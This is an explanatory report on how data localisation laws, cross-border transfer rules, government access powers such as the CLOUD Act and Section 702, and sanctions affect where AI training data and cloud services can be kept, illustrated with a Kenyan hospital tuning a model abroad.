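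Since 2018, India's central bank has required payment companies to store the full details of payments made within India only on systems in India. Companies may process a payment abroad, but they must bring the data back and delete the foreign copy within a day. A day is long enough to run a trained fraud-detection model on the payment, but the rule prevents developers from collecting years of Indian payment data abroad to train a new one.

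India's general privacy law is much looser. From 13 May 2027 it will let companies send personal data to any country the government has not barred, according to Mondaq's *Cross-Border Data Transfers Under India's DPDP Act* (2026). The law leaves the central bank's rule in place.

China also requires much of the processing to happen within the country. Operators of critical infrastructure and companies that handle data on large numbers of people must store personal data in mainland China, and letting someone abroad view it counts as an export. Since 2024, most other companies have been able to export non-sensitive personal data on up to 100,000 people a year without any procedure. For 100,000 to a million people, they need a standard contract or a certificate. For more than a million, or for sensitive data on more than 10,000, they must pass a government security assessment. A Chinese hospital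 that wanted to tune a model in Singapore on 20,000 patients' records would therefore need the state's approval. *Case Studies* (2025) describes the 2024 easing of these rules, which the government first proposed in September 2023, as an attempt to win back foreign investors.

Australia bars the operators of its national electronic health record system from holding or processing the records abroad. ITIF (2022), an American think tank that campaigns against data localisation, argued that the ban stops radiology laboratories from using better foreign AI. But the ban applies only to the system's operators, so it doesn't cover scans that a laboratory keeps for itself. A foreign developer could also install its model on machines in Australia.

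The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets conditions on sending personal data abroad, but the EU has no general requirement to store data locally. A German hospital can send records without special paperwork to a country whose protection the European Commission has judged adequate, such as Japan. For other countries, the hospital usually signs standard clauses with the recipient and must check that local law, for example on government access, would not prevent the recipient from following them. *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU* (2025) loaded popular websites, located the servers that responded and found that data mostly stayed in the EU. The measurements could not show whether companies were obeying the law or putting servers near their users.

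Kenya has conditions of this kind as well as its local copy rule. In September 2026 its data protection regulator confirmed that storing personal data on a foreign cloud counts as a transfer, according to Legal 500's *Data Without Borders?* (2026). To send its records to Frankfurt for two weeks, the hospital would have to sign a contract with safeguards, assess the risk that foreign authorities could get the records, and record what it sent, when and to whom. Health records are sensitive data, so it would also need its patients' consent. The regulator could still suspend the transfer.

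### How many countries have them

The latest international count of data localisation measures dates from early 2023, and a DCO (2026) report still used it. In *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures*, a paper for the OECD, Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez (2023) found close to a hundred measures in 40 countries, counting only explicit requirements to store or process data domestically. More than two-thirds of the measures required both domestic storage and domestic processing, and also banned exports of the data. Measures of this strictest kind made up nine in ten of those outside the OECD and a third of those in member countries.

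The number rose quickly after 2015 but only slowly at the end. The OECD's count for 2021 was already 92 measures in 39 countries, according to techUK's *Mapping Data Localisation Measures*. In a more recent but much smaller survey, Cullen International's *Global trends in cloud regulation* (2025), eight of 14 jurisdictions required local storage of at least some personal data.

Wider definitions give much larger totals. ITIF, which also counts indirect restrictions, found 144 measures in 62 countries in 2021, up from 67 in 35 countries four years earlier (Help Net Security, *Data-localization policies are spreading rapidly around the world*). Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026) count 172 countries and autonomous regions with laws that restricted or complicated sending personal data abroad in 2024 (*The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*). Conditions on transfer are therefore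 far more common than requirements to keep data in the country.

### The American rule on bulk data

Kässi and Lehdonvirta put the United States in their least restrictive group because it has no general law on sending personal data abroad. Since April 2025, however, a Justice Department rule has limited deals that would give certain countries access to large amounts of Americans' personal data. The rule applies to the same six countries that the NIH has shut out of its genetic archives, including Russia and China (with Hong Kong and Macau). It also covers people who live in those countries and companies that are based there or at least half owned from there. On its *Data Security* page, the Justice Department calls the restrictions "effectively export controls" and lists the development of AI among the uses it wants to prevent.

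The rule applies once the data passes a certain size, added up over 12 months:

| Kind of data | Applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as proteins and RNA | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as faces and voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Precise locations | 1,000 devices |
| Health records or financial records | 10,000 people |
| Identifiers, such as social security numbers linked to names | 100,000 people |

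The thresholds apply even if names are removed or the files are encrypted. According to the Justice Department, a mixed dataset is subject to the lowest threshold for any type of data in it. A hospital with 5,000 patients' health records would be below the threshold, but adding the same patients' genomes would lower it to 100 people. Data about government employees and sensitive government sites is covered in any amount.

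American companies may not sell data above these thresholds to buyers from the six countries. Companies that meet the government's security requirements may give suppliers, employees and investors from those countries access to the data, but not to genomes or the other molecular data. *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026) gives the maximum civil penalty as $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Deliberate violations can bring 20 years in prison.

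An American hospital with 20,000 patients therefore can't sell their records to a Chinese AI developer. It could in theory train a model on chips rented from a Chinese-owned cloud, but the security requirements are meant to keep the provider from seeing the data, and chips normally need readable data during training. For genomes, the ban also covers hiring by suppliers such as cloud companies. In one example in the Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), an American cloud company that specialises in health data breaks the rule by hiring technicians in one of the six countries, even though the technicians can access the genomes only in encrypted form.

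Several kinds of access remain legal. If the clinic had chosen a European cloud company, and that company had hired the same technicians without the clinic's involvement, nobody would have broken the rule. The rule also does not cover data in open-access repositories or much federally funded research, including research funded by the NIH. The NIH's own ban on institutions in the six countries covers part of that gap. Only Americans count toward the thresholds, so the rule does little to protect UK Biobank's British volunteers.

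### Whether localisation works

Governments hope that localisation will make companies easier to supervise, give the state bargaining power over foreign providers, and keep some of the money made from local data in the country.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta tested whether stricter data transfer laws bring data centres to a country. They had an AI model grade the laws of 158 countries from 0 to 6, and a person who independently graded 20 of the laws gave the same grade every time. By 2024, 71 of the countries had rules at least as strict as the GDPR. Kässi and Lehdonvirta then compared data centre openings before and after each country tightened its law with openings in countries that hadn't.

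In most countries, the researchers found no response to the laws. In countries whose industries sell mainly to consumers, openings rose by about a third, and the researchers estimate that these countries would have had 22% fewer sites without the laws. Openings there had not been growing faster before the laws. Cryptocurrency mining centres, which handle no personal data, did not increase, so a general building boom is an unlikely explanation.

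This supports part of the economic case for localisation, but only in some countries, and the measure was the number of sites rather than chips or profits. An American company may run the new site and take most of the earnings home. Poorer countries bore the same compliance costs with no measurable increase in data centres, which fits the objection that many markets are too small to attract modern ones. If Kenya banned processing patient records abroad today, the hospital would have to wait for chips such as Cassava's before it could tune its model.

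A country's bargaining power also seems to depend on the size of its market. Apple moved its Chinese users' cloud data to a Chinese-run data centre in 2018 to comply with local law. LinkedIn did not move its Russian users' data to Russia, and Russia blocked the site in 2016.

Supervision is easier when inspectors can reach the machines, but governments can also demand access to data wherever it is. Rules requiring such access are becoming more common, mostly in OECD countries, according to the Hinrich Foundation's summary of the OECD's work. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) bars financial regulators from requiring local machines as long as they have immediate and complete access to the data. CIPESA's *Which Way for Data Localisation in Africa?* reports critics' concern that localisation helps governments spy on their citizens.

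Most estimates of what these laws cost come from companies that would rather not have them. In a questionnaire that Del Giovane and colleagues cite, businesses said localisation could raise the cost of managing data by 15–55%, depending on the type of measure. A later OECD study, summarised in ITIF's *Data flow data storage prohibitions could have sizeable impact on global GDP* (2025), used a model of world trade to estimate that world output would fall by 4.5% if every country fully restricted data flows. No country proposes full restriction, and the study found that abolishing all the rules would also reduce output, because people would trust online services less.

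The two sides disagree most about security. In *Risks to cybersecurity from data localization, organized by techniques, tactics and procedures* (2024), Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues argue that localisation could prevent security teams from comparing signs of trouble across many countries, which is how they spot attacks. In their model, a defender who sees half as many internet addresses takes more than twice as long to notice a new attack. Some of the co-authors work for CrowdStrike, which sells this kind of monitoring.

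Breach records don't show such a large effect. American University's *Do data localization policies really improve cybersecurity outcomes?* (2026) reports that Akoto, Bradshaw and Herr compared countries with and without localisation laws and found no discernible difference in the likelihood of breaches. That counts against governments' promises of better security, but it gives little support to the prediction that security will get much worse. A government could avoid much of the harm in the model by exempting security data from its law.

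### When the model leaves and the data stays

Localisation laws apply to data, but a developer can often get most of what it wants from the data without moving it. Suppose a foreign company trains a model in Nairobi on a petabyte of a hospital's scans. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes, so the company could leave every scan in Kenya and send the model home in two minutes, over a connection that would take 93 days to send the scans.

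No country appears to have a general law that closes this gap, but a few rules deal with parts of it. The American bulk data rule treats a model differently depending on whether it can reveal its training data. In the Justice Department's example, the American subsidiary of a company from one of the six countries trains a chatbot on Americans' health records. If the chatbot can reproduce the records when prompted, and the subsidiary knows or should know this, the subsidiary may not sell its parent company a subscription. The rule would presumably allow a subscription to a model that only reports whether a scan shows a fracture.

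The EU's privacy regulators took a similar view in December 2024, when they said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it is insignificant. Otherwise the GDPR applies to the model, presumably including its conditions on transferring personal data abroad.

The strictest rule covers genetic data from the American government's controlled archives. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats a generative model trained on such data, including its parameters, as a derivative of the data. Researchers may share the model only with other approved users, and may not keep it when their project ends. The NIH does not have to show that a particular model leaks the data it was trained on. The rule is a temporary condition on access, pending further guidance, and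 binds only people who use the NIH's data.

China controls some exports of the technology itself. In 2020 it added algorithms that use people's data to recommend content to its list of restricted exports, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. The restriction applies wherever the algorithms' training data came from.

Privacy law therefore mainly addresses the risk that a model might reveal private information about someone. A country that wants a share of the model's value has to get it another way, such as through a contract. For example, the hospital could refuse to give access to its scans unless the developer agreed to let Kenyan hospitals use the finished model for free.

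### Federated learning

Federated learning is a method for training a model on data that stays where it is. Google researchers gave it the name in 2016, and a typical version works like this:

1. A coordinator sends the same starting model to every hospital taking part.
2. Each hospital trains the model for a while on its own records, using its own machines.
3. Each hospital sends back its changed parameters and no records.
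4. The coordinator averages the parameters, giving more weight to hospitals with more records, and sends out the new version for the next round.

If hospitals with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 records return values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for the same parameter, the new value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.44.

In 2021 Dayan and colleagues reported training a model this way at 20 institutions around the world to predict how much oxygen Covid patients would need. On average, it scored 16% better than models that single institutions trained on their own data. The method works less well when hospitals' records differ greatly, and every hospital needs suitable chips.

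Keeping records local doesn't make them completely safe. In 2019, MIT researchers showed they could reconstruct training images from the updates a participant sends. Hospitals can reduce this risk by combining their updates before the coordinator sees them, or by adding random noise, which makes the model somewhat less accurate.

Federated learning could in principle let the Kenyan hospital train one model on its own patients and UK Biobank's volunteers without sending any records to London. But UK Biobank would have to release updated parameters after every round, which its staff would find as hard to check as a finished model. Federated learning also doesn't settle who gets the value of the data, because the coordinator ends up with a model trained on all of it unless the hospitals have agreed otherwise.

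### Trade agreements that forbid localisation

By 2022, 27 trade agreements involving 32 countries banned data localisation, with various exceptions, according to Del Giovane and colleagues. The USMCA forbids its members to require companies to use or locate computing facilities in their territory as a condition of doing business there. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that includes Japan, Canada and Vietnam, has almost the same wording but allows exceptions for legitimate public policy aims. The agreement between the EU and Britain also forbids either side to require locally certified equipment. None of these bans stops a country from setting privacy conditions on transfers.

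Exceptions in trade agreements leave governments considerable room to restrict where data is kept. The USMCA's digital trade chapter doesn't apply to government purchasing, or for the most part to data that a government holds, so Canada can still require a supplier to keep public records in Canada. Michael Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, reports that the United States nevertheless criticises Canada and four other countries in its latest list of trade barriers for restricting government purchases of cloud services, and is using bilateral pressure to get localisation rules withdrawn.

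In 2023 the United States stopped backing a proposed ban on data localisation rules in World Trade Organization talks, saying it wanted room to regulate its own technology companies. It now presses other countries to let data out, while limiting what data about its own citizens can go to six countries, including China and Russia. Both policies can be legal because trade agreements usually allow exceptions for national security, and neither China nor Russia is in the USMCA or the CPTPP.

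### Communities that claim their own data

Some communities claim authority over data about them, whatever their government decides. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes how Indigenous nations in Canada have asserted such rights since 1998 through the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession. Under these principles, a First Nation would decide as a group who may study its health data, and would keep the data itself or choose who does. Storing the data on a server in Ottawa would satisfy a localisation law but might not satisfy OCAP, because the claim is partly against the federal government.

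Privacy law relies mostly on individual consent, which can fail to protect a group from harm. Members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood for diabetes research and later learned that scientists had also used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. Arizona State University settled the case in 2010, paying $700,000 and returning the samples. If scientists had trained a model on the samples' genetic data, undoing that use would have been much harder than returning the samples.

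The principles have little statutory force. Canadian universities follow similar rules because research funders require it, and communities otherwise depend on contracts and on holding the data themselves. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of speech from its community and declined to sell the recordings to foreign companies. It built its own speech recognition software and licenses the data only for uses that benefit Māori. But it can control only the recordings it holds, and OpenAI trained its Whisper speech model on more than a thousand hours of audio labelled as Māori, gathered from the internet.

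## How governments obtain data through cloud providers

Keeping a dataset in one country does not stop another country's government from getting it, because a government can order a company based in its territory to hand over data stored abroad. Suppose an American company runs a data centre in Frankfurt. A German court can order the staff there to hand over a disk, and an American court can order the company's head office to copy the same files over the network. Under its own law, neither court needs the other's permission.

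### A warrant under the CLOUD Act

The current American rule grew out of a drug investigation in which a judge approved a warrant in 2013 for a Microsoft customer's emails. Microsoft refused to hand over the emails it kept on a server in Ireland, arguing that the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law behind such warrants, did not apply to data stored abroad. A federal appeals court agreed in July 2016. According to the US Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), some providers then refused to produce data from foreign servers even for crimes committed in the United States by Americans.

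Location was an awkward test for cloud data because providers split files into pieces and move them between countries, so they may not know where a file is at a given moment. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. A provider must now disclose any data in its "possession, custody, or control", in the United States or elsewhere. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020), co-written by the law professor Peter Swire, treats control as the test that replaced location.

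An order goes through these steps:

1. An investigator swears to a judge that there is probable cause to believe that a specific crime has occurred and that a particular account holds evidence of it. This is the standard for the contents of files and messages. A subpoena is enough for a customer's name and payment details.
2. The judge signs a warrant that describes the data. The customer does not have to be American.
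3. The investigator serves the warrant on the provider. American courts have power over any company based in the United States, and over some foreign companies that do enough business there.
4. The provider's lawyers check that the warrant is valid and that the company controls the data. Some courts ask whether it has a legal right to get the files, and others whether it can get them in practice. If head office can simply fetch files from a German subsidiary's servers, it probably controls them under the second test.
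5. The provider either challenges the warrant or copies the files and sends them. A court can forbid it to tell the customer.

A provider has 14 days to ask a judge to cancel or narrow an order that would make it break foreign law. It can do this only if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States, and only if the foreign country has an agreement with the United States under the CLOUD Act. For any other country, the provider has to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which a judge weighs the two countries' interests.

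The agreements also let each country's police send orders directly to the other's providers. Previously they had to ask the other government for help, which can take many months. Orders must concern serious crime and name specific people or accounts, and foreign police may not target Americans. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. Talks with the EU began in 2019 but had stalled by September 2025 (Christakis, 2025, *When Governments Pull the Plug*).

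Without an agreement, an American provider in Frankfurt can be held in contempt by an American judge if it refuses a warrant, or fined by a European regulator if it complies. Biometric Update's *US defense of CLOUD Act puts digital ID procurement in focus* explains that the EU's privacy regulators do not consider a foreign authority's demand a sufficient legal ground in itself for sending personal data abroad.

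### Section 702

Warrants are for investigating crime. American intelligence agencies have a separate power under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008. It lets them collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States from American providers without a court order for each person.

Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence describe the kinds of intelligence they want and the procedures analysts will follow. A special court, which works mostly in secret, reviews the plan and can approve it for up to a year. The court has approved four topics: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, drug trafficking. Analysts then choose their targets, along with the phone numbers or email addresses each one uses, and write down their reasons. The government sends the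 provider a directive to hand over the data and give any help needed to collect it. The provider can challenge the directive before the same court, which can punish a provider that refuses to obey.

Under Section 702, the government can target a person or organisation without suspecting them of a crime, as long as it expects them to have, receive or communicate foreign intelligence. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, 20% more than the year before. FISA orders that require a judge to find probable cause for each target covered only 606. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down a data transfer arrangement with the United States, largely because it thought American surveillance law, including Section 702, gave Europeans too little protection.

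In 2024 Congress expanded the list of companies that must help the government obtain data. The list now includes most service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Cloud providers were already covered, but the change probably added some companies that run data centres for others. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the government could now compel "a dizzying range" of American companies and organisations to help.

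Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026, but the secret court had reportedly renewed its approval in March, and existing orders stay valid until they run out, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Collection can therefore continue until March 2027. Jay Clayton, the current director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* He still wanted a quick renewal in case providers began refusing to comply.

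The main dispute in Congress is whether agents should need a warrant to search the collected data for information about Americans. A warrant requirement would not protect a customer in Nairobi or Berlin. Foreigners would gain far more protection if Congress let the power lapse permanently, because the agencies would then generally have to show a judge that each target was a foreign power or its agent.

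### China's laws

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep what they learn about it secret. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must also cooperate when the police or security agencies collect data for a criminal investigation or for national security. The agencies need approval, but not from an independent court. The law also forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or police without government permission.

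Lawyers disagree about how far these duties extend abroad. Huawei commissioned a legal opinion that concluded they did not bind its foreign subsidiaries. Critics replied that the text did not rule out applying them to subsidiaries abroad, and that a Chinese parent company could hardly refuse its own government. In 2019 Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said that China did not ask its companies to spy on other countries and would not do so.

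The clearest difference from the United States is that no Chinese provider is known to have fought an intelligence request in court, whereas Microsoft fought its warrant for more than four years and won in the appeals court. This matters most to customers in countries such as Ghana, Zambia and Senegal, where Richardson and colleagues found that Chinese companies run data centres.

### How often it happens

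On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data held by Microsoft would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux said he could not guarantee it, but that it had never happened. He also said Microsoft resisted unfounded requests and tried to redirect investigators to the customer.

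The first half of his answer follows from American law, and any American provider that can read its customers' data would have to say the same. The second half is harder to check, but the providers' published figures suggest such cases are rare. By mid-2025, AWS had reported no case since 2020 of giving the American government content that a business or public body stored outside the United States. Microsoft has reported a few. In some half-years, at least one warrant led it to disclose content that a foreign business customer stored abroad.

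These figures leave out a good deal:

- **Small customers and individuals.** Microsoft's business figures cover organisations that buy more than 50 user accounts, so a village clinic may not appear in them. It counts consumers separately, and warrants for their content abroad have been much more common.
- **Intelligence orders.** American law lets providers publish these only in broad bands, such as 0 to 499, and after a delay. A single order can cover many accounts. Microsoft and Google have reported fewer than 500 orders for content in a half-year that affected many thousands of accounts, but the bands don't show how many belonged to foreign hospitals or companies.
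- **Chinese orders.** No large Chinese cloud provider is known to publish what its own government asks for.

There is fairly good evidence that American criminal warrants seldom reach the files of large foreign organisations. Outsiders can't tell whether the same is true of intelligence collection. The government's count of Section 702 targets doesn't show which providers supplied the data or whether any of it came from business customers.

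### Keys that the customer holds

A provider can hand over only the data it has. In October 2026, the messaging service Signal answered an American subpoena with only the dates a user had opened an account and last connected, because it had no other data on the user, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

Cloud customers can get similar protection for stored files by keeping the encryption keys. The provider's software encrypts each file with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a master key that stays on the customer's own equipment. Whenever a program needs the file, the software must send the data key to that equipment to be unlocked. If the customer refuses to unlock it, the provider can give a government only encrypted files. Microsoft and Google sell versions of this. A cheaper and more common arrangement keeps the master key in the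 provider's own key service, where the customer decides who may use it. This protects better against a careless employee than against an order to the provider. Neither arrangement hides who the customer is, when it connected or how much it stored.

Governments can also target the encryption itself. Early in 2025, Britain ordered Apple to weaken the encryption of its cloud backups, and Apple instead withdrew the protected version from British customers. Bob Goodlatte, who helped write the CLOUD Act, now wants Congress to bar agreements with governments that issue such orders (Goodlatte and Nojeim, 2025, *Leverage the CLOUD Act To Protect Encryption*). US Senator Ron Wyden has asked for a similar safeguard in the agreement the United States is negotiating with Canada.

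AI training weakens this defence because it normally needs readable records. Once the customer's equipment unlocks the data key, the key and the readable records are both in the provider's machine. Some methods can compute on data while it stays encrypted, but they are thousands of times too slow for training a large model.

Protected hardware closes part of the gap. On a machine with a suitable processor and H100 chips, it works roughly as follows:

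1. The customer starts a virtual machine in protected mode. The processor encrypts its memory, and the AI chip blocks outside software from reading its own.
2. The processor and the AI chip each produce a signed report of the hardware and software they are running.
3. The customer checks the signatures against the chip makers' certificates. This step is called attestation.
4. If the reports are in order, the customer's equipment releases the data key to the protected machine, and training begins.

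Protected mode slows many inference jobs only slightly, but the slowdown can be larger when a job constantly moves data between the processor and the AI chip, because the system has to encrypt that traffic. Supply also limits its use. Microsoft's and Google's first protected H100 machines had one chip each, which is a poor fit for a job that needs eight.

The weakest point is physical access. In October 2025 researchers showed that a device costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract the secret key an Intel processor uses to sign its reports. With that key, an attacker could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, including a machine with Nvidia's chips. On AMD machines, the device recovered secret keys that software was using inside a protected virtual machine. The chip makers replied that their designs were not meant to stop physical attacks. That is reasonable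 if the threat is a distant hacker, but less so if it is a government that can give orders to the people in the building. The customer also has to trust the chip makers, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which are all American.

Whether a government could make a provider tamper with a running machine depends on the legal power it uses. The CLOUD Act covers data that a provider already holds or controls, and it is doubtful that an ordinary warrant could require tampering. A Section 702 directive can demand any assistance that the collection needs, which leaves more room for such a requirement. In both cases, protected hardware makes copying the data difficult and conspicuous instead of routine, and most investigators would probably look for the evidence elsewhere.

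### The Kyndryl decision and the American defence

In November 2025 the American company Kyndryl announced that it would buy Solvinity, a Dutch cloud company, for about €100 million. Solvinity runs the servers behind DigiD, the login that more than 16 million people use for Dutch tax, pension and health services. The sale would have left the data in the Netherlands but put the company running the servers under American ownership.

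The Dutch government blocked the US takeover of Solvinity on 26 May 2026. It was the first time its investment screening bureau, set up in 2020, had stopped an American purchase, according to CNA's *Dutch block US takeover of Solvinity as against public interest*. The government did not explain the danger in detail. Techzine's *Dutch blockade of U.S. takeover gets positive reception despite many flaws* reports that the bureau was worried that the CLOUD Act and FISA could be used to get DigiD data. Critics also feared that Washington could switch the service off.

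The Dutch interior minister and the agency responsible for DigiD, however, had called the risk of American intervention acceptable. DigiD does not hold the medical and financial records that people reach through it, and there is no public evidence that American authorities ever sought its data. Solvinity and its owner appealed in June. Kyndryl had dropped its bid by late August (Gore-Langton, 2026, *US tech firm drops takeover bid for DigiD operator Solvinity*), and on 13 October the government confirmed its ban. The government was judging what American ownership would make possible, since nothing had yet gone wrong.

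The American government regards such fears as exaggerated. On 23 November 2026 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told American diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act and to raise it with their host governments by 19 December. In his cable he objected to French and proposed EU rules that limit foreign providers in sensitive work, according to Hindustan Times' *Rubio tells diplomats to defend law*. He also told diplomats to distinguish the Act from China's rules, under which, he said, companies must hand over data without "any effective appeal rights or due process".

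There are several good arguments for the American position. An independent judge has to approve each warrant for content. Since 2017 the Justice Department has advised its prosecutors to ask an organisation for its data before going to its cloud provider, unless this would harm the investigation. The department also says that the Act gave it no new power, and that more than 60 countries have promised under a cybercrime treaty to keep the legal authority to demand data that companies on their territory control. In 2024, for example, a Canadian court ordered OVHcloud, a French provider, to hand over subscriber data from servers in France, Britain and Australia, so buying from a European company doesn't put data beyond the reach of every foreign court.

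The claim about new powers is more doubtful. Other American courts had disagreed with the 2016 ruling, but until Congress acted it was binding in the states the appeals court covers, including New York. A foreign government may also care less about prosecutors' use of warrants than about Section 702, which does not require a judge to approve each target. The low counts reflect past restraint, and a future administration could ask for more. These are reasons to treat the CLOUD Act as a modest risk for most organisations, and American surveillance as a larger risk for the few that hold something an intelligence agency would want.

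### The hospital's records

The Kenyan hospital is training its model on an American company's machines in Frankfurt. The American order most likely to affect it is a warrant about one patient. For example, prosecutors in New York might suspect a man of defrauding Americans and want to know whether he was in a Nairobi ward on a certain day. They can't compel the hospital to hand over its records. They can ask the Kenyan government for help and wait, or serve a warrant on the provider, whose staff could copy all 5 gigabytes of the hospital's notes in under a minute.

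To resist, the provider could ask the judge to consider comity and point to the GDPR, which binds its German operation even though the patients are Kenyan. It could not use the Act's 14-day procedure, because neither Kenya nor Germany has an agreement with the United States under the Act.

Section 702 would be the greater worry if the hospital treats politicians. A minister's illness could interest an agency that collects intelligence on foreign governments, even if neither the minister nor the hospital had done anything wrong. Analysts would have to start from an identifier the target uses, such as a phone number or email address, so records without names or contact details would be much harder to exploit.

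The hospital can therefore reduce its exposure by removing names, phone numbers and addresses from the notes before uploading them. It can keep the master key in Nairobi, release it only for the two weeks of training, and train in protected mode if the provider has a large enough machine. Afterwards it should delete the provider's copies of the notes and the tuned model, since the model may have memorised parts of the notes. An order that arrived a month later would then produce little more than bills and connection records.

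If the hospital waits for Cassava's chips in Kenya, American investigators who want its records will first have to show that US courts have jurisdiction over Cassava. The Kenyan authorities can already demand the records from the hospital. They will also be able to demand them from the data centre, and the hospital might not find out.

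## How access to cloud services and AI models is cut off

A government can order a provider to stop serving a customer, which may then lose its email, its databases or the AI model that its software relies on. An order to copy the customer's files, by contrast, leaves its systems running. Providers sometimes cut customers off by their own choice, and customers can also lose access when data centres break down or come under attack.

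| Cause | Who decides | How fast it takes effect | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | A government names the target, and each provider works out what it must stop | At once, unless the government issues a licence that allows more time | Ask for a licence or for removal from the list, or sue the government |
| Export control order | A government department, in the United States the Commerce Department | Within hours | Little, because the order goes to the provider |
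| The provider's own terms | The provider | Minutes to weeks | Complain to the provider or sue under the contract |
| Failure or attack | Nobody, or the attacker | Minutes | Switch to a copy elsewhere, if it has one |

### The prosecutor's email

The best-known case involves the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and genocide. In November 2024 its judges issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. President Trump responded in February 2025 with an order allowing sanctions on people involved in the court's cases against Americans or Israelis. The first target was Karim Khan, then the court's chief prosecutor. Anyone under American jurisdiction who supplied him with money, goods or technology risked a fine and up to 20 years in prison.

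In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. The report, which Africanews (2025) republished, relied on court staff, and Microsoft had not answered the agency's questions. About two weeks later, Microsoft (2025) said it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official" and had never stopped or suspended its services to the court.

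That statement did not make clear who had disconnected Khan. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, repeated the denial in June, but the company declined to explain what it meant by "disconnection", according to Techzine. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, gave a fuller answer when British MPs questioned him in February 2026. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he says that ending the account was the court's decision, because the court can switch its own users on and off.

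In both accounts, Khan lost his email because of the sanctions while the rest of the court kept its service. They differ on who cut him off, and neither Microsoft nor the court has published the records that would settle it. According to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*, a German magazine reported in June 2025 that Microsoft's lawyers now thought customers should decide who gets an account, and that the company would no longer intervene in such cases. This suggests that Microsoft had intervened before, which would support the court staff's account, though the report is second-hand. Even if Milward is right, the court made its choice knowing that Microsoft could face prosecution for serving Khan.

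Companies often cut off more services than the law requires, because wrongly serving a sanctioned person may land them in court, while wrongly refusing someone usually loses them only a customer. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the ICC, lost credit cards issued in the Netherlands and Canada after the United States sanctioned her, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*. She also began losing access to Amazon and Google services. Her French colleague Nicolas Guillou can't place an online order if an American intermediary is involved.

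The court relied on American technology for more than email. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article on the news site Justice Info, describes how the court's prosecutors moved evidence to cloud software from Relativity, a Chicago company, under a five-year contract worth $2.5 million. They also used AI to sort material sent by witnesses and governments. After the sanctions, the court reportedly made backup copies of its evidence and paid staff several months in advance.

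In October 2025 the International Criminal Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government owns. The change covers only about 1,800 workstations, according to heise online's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*. It was still under way in early 2026. To do without American suppliers, the court would also have to move its evidence to another platform, which would probably be harder than replacing office software.

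### Sanctions on the whole court

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court itself. Secretary of State Rubio threatened to cripple it unless it addressed American concerns, above all that it might prosecute Americans. The sanctions froze any assets the court had in the United States and barred Americans from dealing with it. They took legal effect at once, not after 180 days as some reports said, but Treasury licences postponed or removed much of their impact.

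National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* describes the licence terms. One licence lets Americans keep handling the court's ordinary business, such as salaries, rent and insurance, until 7 April 2027. Another covers internet services, office software, cybersecurity, data storage and related cloud services, and has no end date. Peter Harrell, a visiting scholar at Georgetown University, sees the second licence as an attempt to avoid giving Europeans another reason to stop using American technology companies.

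Harrell's reading is plausible, because the Treasury exempted the services that Europeans most feared losing. But the exemption is a weak guarantee, because the Treasury can withdraw it at any time and it doesn't cover people the United States has sanctioned individually. By August, nine of the court's 18 judges had been sanctioned, according to ABC News' *ICC slams US decision to sanction court's president, prosecution lawyer*. An American provider may therefore host the court's files but can't safely give accounts to half of its judges. If the first licence lapses in April, the court could keep its email but find no bank willing to pay its staff, since European banks also need access to the American financial system.

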